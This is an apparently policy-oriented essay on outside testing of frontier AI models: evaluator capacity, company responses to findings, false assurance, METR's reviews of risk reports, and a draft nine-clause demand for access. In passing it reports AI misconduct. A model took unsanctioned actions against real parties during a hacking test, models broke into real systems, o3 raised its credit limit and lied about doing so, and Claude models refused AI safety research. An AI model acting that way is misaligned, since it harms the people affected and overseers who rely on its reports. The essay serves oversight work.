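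Former employees may also keep shares that they cannot sell for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. She later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable, but a more cautious person might have kept quiet. A developer that welcomes outside testing could release every former employee who joins an evaluator from such a promise, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

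Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, according to Curi. One alternative is a large contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such firms could hire quickly, and their staff have fewer friendships with AI researchers. But they may have less experience with problems such as scheming, and a firm with many corporate clients has its own conflicts of interest.

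### Asking for testing that evaluators can deliver

Requiring developers to fund testing would help most with computing, which they can supply at once. A demand for access could require enough free credits for each test, without the shared usage limits that evaluators complain about, and a contribution to salaries through a fund that the developer does not control. Funding would do less to relieve the shortage of staff in the short run, because training researchers takes time.

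Painter expects the field to grow very fast once industry standards or regulations exist, and expects more company employees to be willing to join METR. His organisation would benefit, and nobody has tested the prediction, but developers' incentives support it to some extent. When testing is voluntary and no evaluator is available, a developer can launch anyway. If a law required the test, the shortage would delay the launch, and developers would have a strong reason to help pay for more evaluators. They would also have a reason to lobby for easier tests, so the law would need to set a minimum depth of testing.

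Until there are more evaluators, a priority rule would make better use of the existing ones. If only the two riskiest models from each developer received a full test, the number of tests would fall from 30 to ten. With the same 600 person-weeks, five people could then spend 12 weeks on each model, long enough to build the kind of new experiments that Apollo didn't have time to build for Claude Opus 4.6. The Frontier Model Forum also favours concentrating outside assessment where it is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but would let developers decide where that is. Evaluators should decide instead, for both released and internal models.

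Under this rule, 20 releases would get no full outside test, and one of them might be more dangerous than it looked. A few days of automated tests on each could reveal an obvious jump in ability, and that model could then move up the queue. Assessing whole companies, as METR prefers, would also catch some problems that testing only selected models would miss. But company assessments cannot fully replace tests at release, because a model's safeguards against misuse by customers may be finished only shortly before launch.

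If an evaluator turns down a test for lack of staff, the developer should publish the date of its request. Readers could then tell whether the company asked well in advance or only a week before launch.

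## A review of 449 evaluation reports: company responses and the risk of false assurance

More staff and money would help evaluators find more problems, but a finding makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy research centre, is an attempt to count how often companies act on evaluators' findings. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper on black-box audits.

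### How the study sorted the findings

Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them in stages.

They first picked out the adverse findings. Each had to come from empirical work, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. They then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

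The review checked whether the company had responded to each significant finding. It counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly with explicit attribution.

| Group of findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
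| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | – |
| Significant findings with a qualifying company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

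Using the developers' own frameworks was a good choice, because a company cannot easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy names. Setting the criteria in advance also made it harder to pick findings that suited a conclusion. But words such as "credible" and "proportionate" leave room for judgement, so two careful people could classify some findings differently.

Governments did little better than companies. The study contrasts AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and calls for AI to have similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the fix.

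### Why a missing response does not prove inaction

A company may fix a problem without announcing it, sometimes for good reason, since describing a repaired jailbreak can show attackers where to look next. It may also have learned of the same weakness from several sources and see no need to credit one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that public reporting on outside audits varies even within a single company, and that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. The study could easily miss a repair made by a company that reports this way.

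Some findings may need no new response. If an evaluator shows that a helpful-only model gives expert advice on viruses, the filters on the public version may already deal with the danger. Other findings may be too recent, since a company had little time to respond to a report from August 2026. The study also covers only published reports, and companies may respond more or less readily to what evaluators tell them privately.

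The count could also overstate companies' responses, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The UK institute kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI was repairing earlier ones.

Silent repairs would have to be very common to reverse the result. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still have had no response. To bring that share below 10%, they would have had to quietly fix at least 137. That seems unlikely, although nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

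The study is therefore stronger evidence about disclosure than about safety. It concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers' responses are consistent, attributable and verifiable. This is still a serious finding, because legislators and customers can't rely on repairs they can't see.

The strict definition also leaves out some kinds of influence. The table applies the definition to four cases from 2025 and 2026. The last column is inferred from the definition and does not report how the study coded the cases.

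| Outside work | What the company did | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported | Probably |
| Andon Labs' vending-machine test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic warned customers about instructions to maximise profit | Doubtful, since a warning changes neither the model nor its safeguards |
| METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments | OpenAI changed its experiments | Probably not, since a better test is not a mitigation |
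| UK institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work | Probably, if the changes address the behaviour the institute reported |

A duty to respond would make a later count of company responses much more informative. For each serious finding, the developer could publish, within a fixed period, what it changed or why it changed nothing. GovAI also favours publishing developers' responses alongside evaluators' findings, so that readers can judge whether the proposed action is adequate. This would take little extra work for a company that had already decided what to do, and it could leave out details that would help an attacker.

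### What OpenAI changed after the gpt-oss review

The outside review of OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments on its downloadable gpt-oss models is among the best-documented cases of outsiders changing a developer's work before a release. A developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, so mistakes in the testing are especially serious.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as having "High" capability, the level in its safety framework at issue in the review.

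OpenAI corrected problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA and reran all the models. It used o3 to insert errors into biology procedures and added these procedures to the practice material for fine-tuning. It also published data that help distinguish a model's refusals from a lack of ability.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent item, its request for clear criteria for classing a model as High, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore improved the measurement without learning what result would have counted as too dangerous.

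| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether to release the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's account, and it asked METR to remove a reference to an early draft of its paper, which it considered confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of the missing thresholds, the point on which OpenAI had been least forthcoming. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

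### Anthropic's response to the Mythos 5 incident

On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 attempts. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

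Later that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced changes it had made since this incident and three others it had found itself. It attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This public response named the institute, though Anthropic's own discoveries may have prompted some of the changes. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

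Outside scrutiny can also have an effect before the outsiders find anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for models that had broken into real systems, but left some transcripts out. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

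METR had not yet examined the transcripts, so a count of responses to published findings would miss this benefit. The case also shows how incomplete a company's first account can be, even when the company appears to have searched in good faith.

### The charge of false legitimacy

Some critics think voluntary testing is actively harmful. In their account, the developer chooses the evaluator and sets the terms. The evaluator does what testing it can and reports that this is too little to establish that the model is safe. The developer then mentions the evaluator at the launch, and legislators and customers conclude that someone competent is checking. Pressure for compulsory testing weakens, and the developer can release an inadequately tested model more easily than if no outsider had examined it.

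In this account, false assurance does not require anyone to lie. An evaluator with a good reputation may even do more harm than one with a poor reputation, because its name reassures more people.

In September 2026 Gyges applied this charge to Anthropic's plan to embed METR, calling the plan a "fig leaf". Beyond the doubts about METR's staffing and independence, Gyges argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check is so implausible that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Gyges adds that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment, as with film ratings, where state control would threaten free speech. Amodei says that AI endangers human survival, a claim filmmakers do not usually make about their films.

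Gyges also says that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond a right to publish. This is the most useful part of the criticism, because a company could sign such an agreement without waiting for a law.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an online forum, argues that evaluations take the burden of proof off AI companies. Experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to make AI safe. The essay argues that such deep disagreement calls for caution. With evaluations, however, the release goes ahead if testers look for danger and fail to find it, although nobody has shown that the model is safe.

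The industry's own language partly supports the critics. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says one possible benefit of outside assessments is to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Confidence is welcome if the claims are true, but an assessment can build confidence without adding much evidence. Readers may also overestimate how much evidence comes from outside. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared at several developers, and developers paid for some of their work.

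GovAI warns that a developer with an exit clause can keep adverse findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place. The review could then give the developer false legitimacy.

The weakest part of the charge is the claim that voluntary testing reduces the pressure for legislation, because there is little evidence that people react that way. Since Anthropic made its pledge, Amodei and the head of MI6 have called for compulsory evaluation. Voluntary testing may have made it easier for the British government to reject such a law in December, but the business secretary's main reasons were different.

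### The reply: partial scrutiny informs the public

Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that critics get much of their evidence from evaluators. Gyges quotes METR's admission about its social ties to AI companies and praises METR's candour. Without METR's reports, the public would not know how unreliable the measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were, or that OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. A ban on partial testing would have removed this information without creating a regulator to do the testing instead.

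Evaluators have also tried to prevent misunderstanding. METR has repeatedly warned against treating its work as formal oversight, including in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and Apollo Research refused to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6.

The other half of the reply is that limited work builds the methods and habits that stricter testing would need. The best evidence is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because METR has now written five such reviews.

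| METR's review | Its view of Anthropic's conclusion | Its view of the evidence, or the limits on publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | METR read unredacted drafts and questioned staff |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests |
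| May 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate to support the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | "Far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was low | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Since then METR has become more willing to criticise the evidence in public, and Anthropic has given up its veto in favour of a right to redact. In the May review, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options. A future regulator could use both the criticism and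 the method.

METR accepted the main conclusion all five times. The risk may well have been low each time, or METR may be reluctant to disagree, and the record doesn't show which. METR came closest to dissenting in May, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR would be unlikely to publish this if it only wanted to please the company.

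### METR's October 2026 review

The October review is a good test of both arguments, because a supporter and a critic of Anthropic could each quote it accurately.

METR examined the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the harm, and that the report considers the right dangers.

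Anthropic gave four reasons for calling severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely". It judged that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each made such misalignment "unlikely". Its deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and the way it trained the current ones each made it only "somewhat unlikely". All four reasons depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment, so one blind spot could weaken them all, and together they support the conclusion less strongly than four independent reasons would. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

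Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Models become more capable with each release, so a conclusion based on their limited abilities will not hold for long. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

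That last doubt limits how much METR's agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that the true risk is high, and the review never raises a false alarm. If the review would detect a high risk nine times in ten, a favourable verdict would lower the reader's estimate to about 1%. If it would detect one only three times in ten, the estimate would fall only to about 7%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

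The critics are right that the review could mislead. It was a fairly light reading of a company document, written under a veto, and anyone can shorten it to "METR agrees that the risk is low". But the review also gave the public information that Anthropic's report alone could not have. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This disclosure helped outsiders who wanted to argue for stricter rules more than the favourable verdict helped Anthropic.

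On this evidence, the review was useful, and the risk of false assurance comes mostly from how others summarise it. That risk would be greater if the evaluator were less willing to publish its doubts.

### How companies and the press describe the reviews

Companies vary in how they describe outside evaluations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's first review as "an independent review", next to an internal one, and did not present it as a certificate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is also modest, describing outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Launch announcements can be less careful. In one, Anthropic named METR just before praising Claude Opus 5.5's alignment, which METR had not assessed.

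The press has been more sceptical than one would expect from the critics' argument, though its headlines are often less careful than its articles. Curi's article for Axios had a headline about "trusted AI cops", which suggests powers no voluntary evaluator has, but the article reported attacks on the evaluators' ties to the companies and to the effective altruism movement. Huo's report for NPR had a headline about how evaluators test whether a model "is safe", but its summary raised doubts about the science and the field's independence. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, in the legal publication Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach would create any meaningful oversight.

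*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is a fair summary of both parts of the verdict, but "affirms" is stronger than METR's "best guess".

A standard public statement would make such summaries depend less on their writers' goodwill. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation produce one, with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, so that the oversight body could hold the company to any repairs.

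A demand for access could also require a developer to print the evaluator's own short summary wherever it cites the work. For the October review, that summary would have needed only two sentences, one stating that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the other that the evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment.

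## What the cases share, and a worked demand

An evaluator's own summary, printed beside a company's claims, is worth reading only if the evaluator worked under decent terms. Those terms have varied widely since 2024. The table compares the weakest and best on record for each term.

| Term | Weakest | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | o3: METR tested earlier checkpoints | GPT-5.6 Sol: METR had the final checkpoint |
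| Depth | Gemini 2.5 Pro: black-box access with safety filters off | GPT-5.6 Sol: raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards |
| Information | o3: part of OpenAI's internal results | Anthropic's automated research: eleven weeks of interviews and internal data |
| Time | Claude Opus 4.6: three working days for the UK institute | GPT-5: four weeks from METR's first access to release |
| Publication | GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions | Four-company pilot: no company had to approve METR's public report |
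| Recipient | Gemini 2.5 Pro: the UK institute received it only after release | GPT-5.6 Sol: two government institutes and several private testers |
| Trigger | Hugging Face incident: OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a release test would have missed it | Four-company pilot: fixed dates, whatever the release schedule |
| Funding | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Google chose and paid testers it did not name | UK institute: public money |
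| Duty to respond | 154 of 179 significant findings had no documented company response | gpt-oss: OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations |

### The terms that keep failing

Although no law required it to, OpenAI gave METR better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than it had given to o3 in April 2025. METR had earlier checkpoints of o3 and no direct view of the model's reasoning, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it had the final checkpoint and the raw chain of thought.

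Testing time shows no such trend. METR's testing windows with OpenAI have lengthened and shortened from one model to the next, and in September 2026 it had only 10 business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers have also been slow to give up control over publication. OpenAI could still block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to redact any non-public information.

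Time and publication are therefore the two terms that most often go unmet, and without publication, outsiders often can't tell whether testers had enough time. The public doesn't know how long METR or the UK institute had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a more extreme case, xAI reported in a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, using a version without refusals or filters. That was the longest window of any company in the comparison, but xAI did not name the evaluators, so nobody could ask them to confirm it.

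The cases do not all support the same demands. Deeper access has sometimes come with less openness. METR learned the most inside Anthropic, but could then publish only a minority of its best evidence. METR's work on o3 supports testing the final checkpoint, while the Hugging Face incident supports looking much earlier, during training. A demand can include both, but the same few evaluators would have to do the work.

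Government institutes are the testers best placed to get a dangerous model held back, but they have a conflict too, because they answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American institute, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A demand that named the institute as the only recipient would depend on it staying independent.

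### A draft in nine clauses

The token wordings in the draft below are invented but close to what companies already publish. In the examples GovAI quotes, Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind also uses "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends outside assessment "where appropriate".

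| Clause | Token wording | Meaningful wording | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | "External parties will test our models as appropriate." | "Outside evaluators test any model we present as our most capable before anyone else outside the company can use it. They assess our internal models every three months and after any serious incident." | Compare launch announcements with the dates of evaluators' reports |
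| 2. Version | "Evaluators will have early access." | "Evaluators have the final checkpoint for at least seven business days before their findings are due. If we change it, the seven days start again." | Compare the version and date in the evaluator's access statement with the release |
| 3. Time | "Evaluators will have sufficient time." | "Evaluators have at least 20 business days between first access and the date their findings are due. We do not release the model before that date." | Count the business days between the published dates |
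| 4. Depth | "Evaluators will have deep access." | "Evaluators have the raw chain of thought, a helpful-only version, token probabilities and fine-tuning on their own data, plus any method our own staff use to test for the same risk." | Compare the evaluator's list of tools with the methods in the system card |
| 5. Information | "We will share relevant information." | "A named senior employee signs written answers to the evaluators' questions. If we refuse a request, we give the evaluator our reason." | Look for the published questions and answers, with redactions marked |
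| 6. Publication | "Evaluators may publish, subject to our review." | "Evaluators publish their conclusions and terms of access without our approval. We may redact only trade secrets, personal or customer data, and details that would help an attacker. Evaluators may say whether a redaction affects their conclusions." | Read the evaluator's own report and its note on independence |
| 7. Recipient | "We work with trusted partners." | "At least one government institute and one evaluator outside government test the model. We name them, and what each tested, on release day." | Match the developer's list against the evaluators' websites |
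| 8. Funding | "We support the evaluation ecosystem." | "We supply the credits the tests need and make no payment that depends on the findings. Each evaluator has access to our next three major models." | Read the evaluator's funding statement, then see who tests the next model |
| 9. Response | "We take all findings seriously." | "Within 30 days of a report, we publish what we changed after each serious finding, or why we changed nothing." | Count the serious findings and the replies |

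The figure in clause 3 comes from the EU Code, which most of the leading Western developers have signed. The seven days in clause 2 come from the invented timetable for a 20-day test and are easier to dispute. An evaluator with automated tests might need only five days, while one whose tests need human experts might want ten.

The second half of clause 4 covers requests that a fixed list would miss. Anthropic's staff weakened an internal pattern associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and described the work in the system card. Under the draft, Apollo Research could have asked to do the same, and readers of the card could have seen whether it got the chance.

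Clause 1 covers only models that the developer presents as its most capable, because covering every release would overload evaluators. A company might market its models more modestly to avoid a test, though that would cost it sales. If evaluators still had too few staff, they could choose which of these models to test for the full four weeks.

Clause 9 lets a company dispute a finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes sending technical disputes to a panel of experts who took no part in the evaluation and paying them from a protected reserve. This arrangement would be worth adding once there are enough experts. Until then, publishing both sides' arguments would be enough.

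A campaigner also has to decide whether to ask for the clauses in a press release, a contract or the company's own safety framework. The framework may soon matter most. According to GovAI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with that part of the law. If the audit covers whether a company follows its own framework, an auditor can check a commitment to "20 business days" far more easily than one to act "as appropriate".

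### Three releases measured against the draft

None of these developers had agreed to the draft, so a failure in the table below is not a broken promise.

| Clause | o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Half met: tested before release, but no regular internal assessment | Half met, for the same reason | Half met, for the same reason |
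| 2. Version | Failed: METR's results came from earlier checkpoints | Half met: early snapshots, with a later check by the UK institute | Half met: final checkpoint, but for an unknown number of days |
| 3. Time | Failed: 15 business days at most for METR | Failed: three working days to less than 12 days | Unknown for METR and the UK institute |
| 4. Depth | Failed: METR could not read the reasoning directly | Probably failed: only Anthropic's staff reported work on activations | Half met: raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but no mention of fine-tuning |
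| 5. Information | Failed: part of OpenAI's internal results | Unknown | Half met: OpenAI answered METR's questionnaire, but the answers are not public |
| 6. Publication | Probably failed: OpenAI's usual contracts require its approval | Unknown, though Apollo co-wrote its own statement | Failed: OpenAI could block some conclusions |
| 7. Recipient | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Funding | Half met: METR took no payment, but had no public promise of future access | Unknown | Half met, as for o3 |
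| 9. Response | Failed: no list of changes beside METR's findings | Half met: a warning to customers after Andon Labs' test | Half met: work on the jailbreaks the UK institute reported |

Only clause 7 passes in all three cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already invite both kinds of tester and name them, so a campaigner who focused a demand to either company on the choice of recipient would mostly be asking for what the company already does.

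Anthropic reports that the UK institute, having tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, later confirmed that its conclusions appeared representative of the final model too. Such a check takes little effort and reduces the problem of relying on early snapshots. It is weaker than a full test of the final version, because it may rest on only a few reruns, but it is much better than leaving readers to guess whether the earlier conclusions still apply.

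GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test of the definition in clause 1. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June and released it widely two weeks later. Under the draft, the first date counts, because people other than testers could use the model from then on. A company could argue that only the second should count, but OpenAI itself called the preview "today's launch". METR published its findings on 26 June, so its work would have met the deadline. The UK institute's might not have, depending on dates that nobody has published.

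The entries marked "unknown" matter as much as the failures. Opus 4.6 has three such entries. GPT-5.6 Sol has one, on the term campaigners complain about most. Some of the missing answers may be reassuring. OpenAI gave several private red-teaming organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6, so METR may also have had plenty of time. Clauses 6 and 7 would settle such questions without changing how anyone tests.

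### What small arrangements have achieved

If companies had refused all outside testing until they could agree to nine clauses, the public would know less about their models. For example, Apollo tested o3 by giving it a limit of 100 computing credits and telling it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied when an administrator asked about the change. OpenAI published the result and added that users should know about such gaps between its models' statements and actions.

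Outside testing has also preceded improvements. The UK institute had about a week to test each of the two Claude models that preceded Opus 4.6. In an earlier audit, it had noticed Claude models refusing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then built a test for such refusals and found a clear improvement in Opus 4.6. The institute's tests also showed a large fall in refusals. The audit may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had other reasons to want fewer refusals, but it led the company to measure the problem.

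Both are findings that a behaviour exists, which a short test can establish as firmly as a long one. Short tests are much worse at showing that a behaviour or ability is absent, as METR found with o1-preview and Apollo found with Opus 4.6. Yet companies usually want to claim absence at launch. Modest access is therefore worth having, as long as nobody claims more from the results than they support.

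There is little sign that independent testing affects releases. Neither METR's complaint about o3 nor Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 visibly delayed a launch. The White House did delay GPT-5.6, but it did not publicly cite any evaluator's finding.

### The risk that a company refuses everything

A campaigner who insists on all nine clauses may end up with none. Companies can release models without outside testing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If a company refused access, evaluators could test only the public version. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a public model can hide its capabilities, that usage limits may prevent enough runs for reliable statistics, and that users would already be able to use any dangerous capabilities.

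An example with invented numbers helps show how much the risk of refusal should count. Suppose a full test would catch a dangerous ability 80% of the time and a token test 30% of the time. Suppose the company would certainly grant token access if asked, but would give no access if it rejected the strict demand for a full test. The strict demand would then catch more dangers only if the company had more than a 37.5% chance of accepting it. If false assurance cancelled out a third of the token test's value, that threshold would fall to 25%. A campaigner who thinks a company very unlikely to agree should therefore ask for less.

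A company that dislikes one clause will usually bargain over it. Total refusal has also become harder for the largest developers. Those that signed the EU Code have already accepted outside evaluation for most new models with systemic risk, and several have publicly backed embedded evaluators. Total refusal is a more serious risk with companies that have promised nothing. With them, it would be sensible to start with clause 7 alone and ask them to name one outside tester.

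SecureBio's experience is some evidence that firm publication terms do not deter developers. It says it follows the same principles in every assessment, including its pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". It also promises to disclose its access window and to say publicly when its access was insufficient.

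OpenAI therefore let an evaluator with these principles test the same model for which it could legally block some of METR's conclusions. The comparison is limited because SecureBio's principles come from its own account, not from a contract OpenAI signed, and because SecureBio's biology scores probably exposed fewer of OpenAI's secrets than METR's questions about incidents inside the company.

### Which clauses to keep

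If a campaigner can win only one clause, it should be clause 6, on publication. An evaluator that can publish its conclusions and its terms of access can tell the public about failures under most of the other clauses, such as that it had six days, that it never saw the final checkpoint or that the company refused to answer its questions. The clause requires no extra evaluators and does not delay a launch. A company also can't easily present token access, such as a three-day test, as proof of safety when the tester has published the number of days.

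The second should be clause 3, on time, with the seven days from clause 2 attached if possible. Depth of access has improved at the leading developers without much outside pressure, but testing windows have not. More time also helps at any depth. Apollo said time was its obstacle with Opus 4.6, and evaluators who can read the raw chain of thought need days to do it properly.

The internal half of clause 1 comes third because several companies are already moving towards embedded evaluators, and because the public would learn very little from an assessment of internal models that the company could suppress. There is still a good case for ranking it higher, since the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Clause 9 comes next because it requires so little of the company, followed by depth and information. Recipient and funding can wait at companies that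 already work with several independent testers.

The best objection to this order is that a right to publish may reduce what evaluators learn. METR defends its agreement with OpenAI partly this way. A company that expected to read about its internal incidents in a public report might stop describing them to evaluators. The public would then have a full report on a less thorough test, and the evaluator would be less able to warn the company.

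This is a real drawback, and clause 6 only partly reduces it. The redactions it allows would protect secret technical details, but they would not let a company hide an embarrassing incident, which may be what worries it most. Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that the drawback need not be very large. Anthropic gave up its veto and still gave METR more information than any developer had before, though it could do so because it kept broad powers of redaction.

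If a developer would open its incident records only on Anthropic's terms, a campaigner should accept those terms in place of clause 6. Readers would lose much of the evidence, but they would still learn the evaluator's conclusion and how far it relied on material they could not see. A campaigner should not accept a full veto, because the public might never learn that the evaluator had reached a conclusion.
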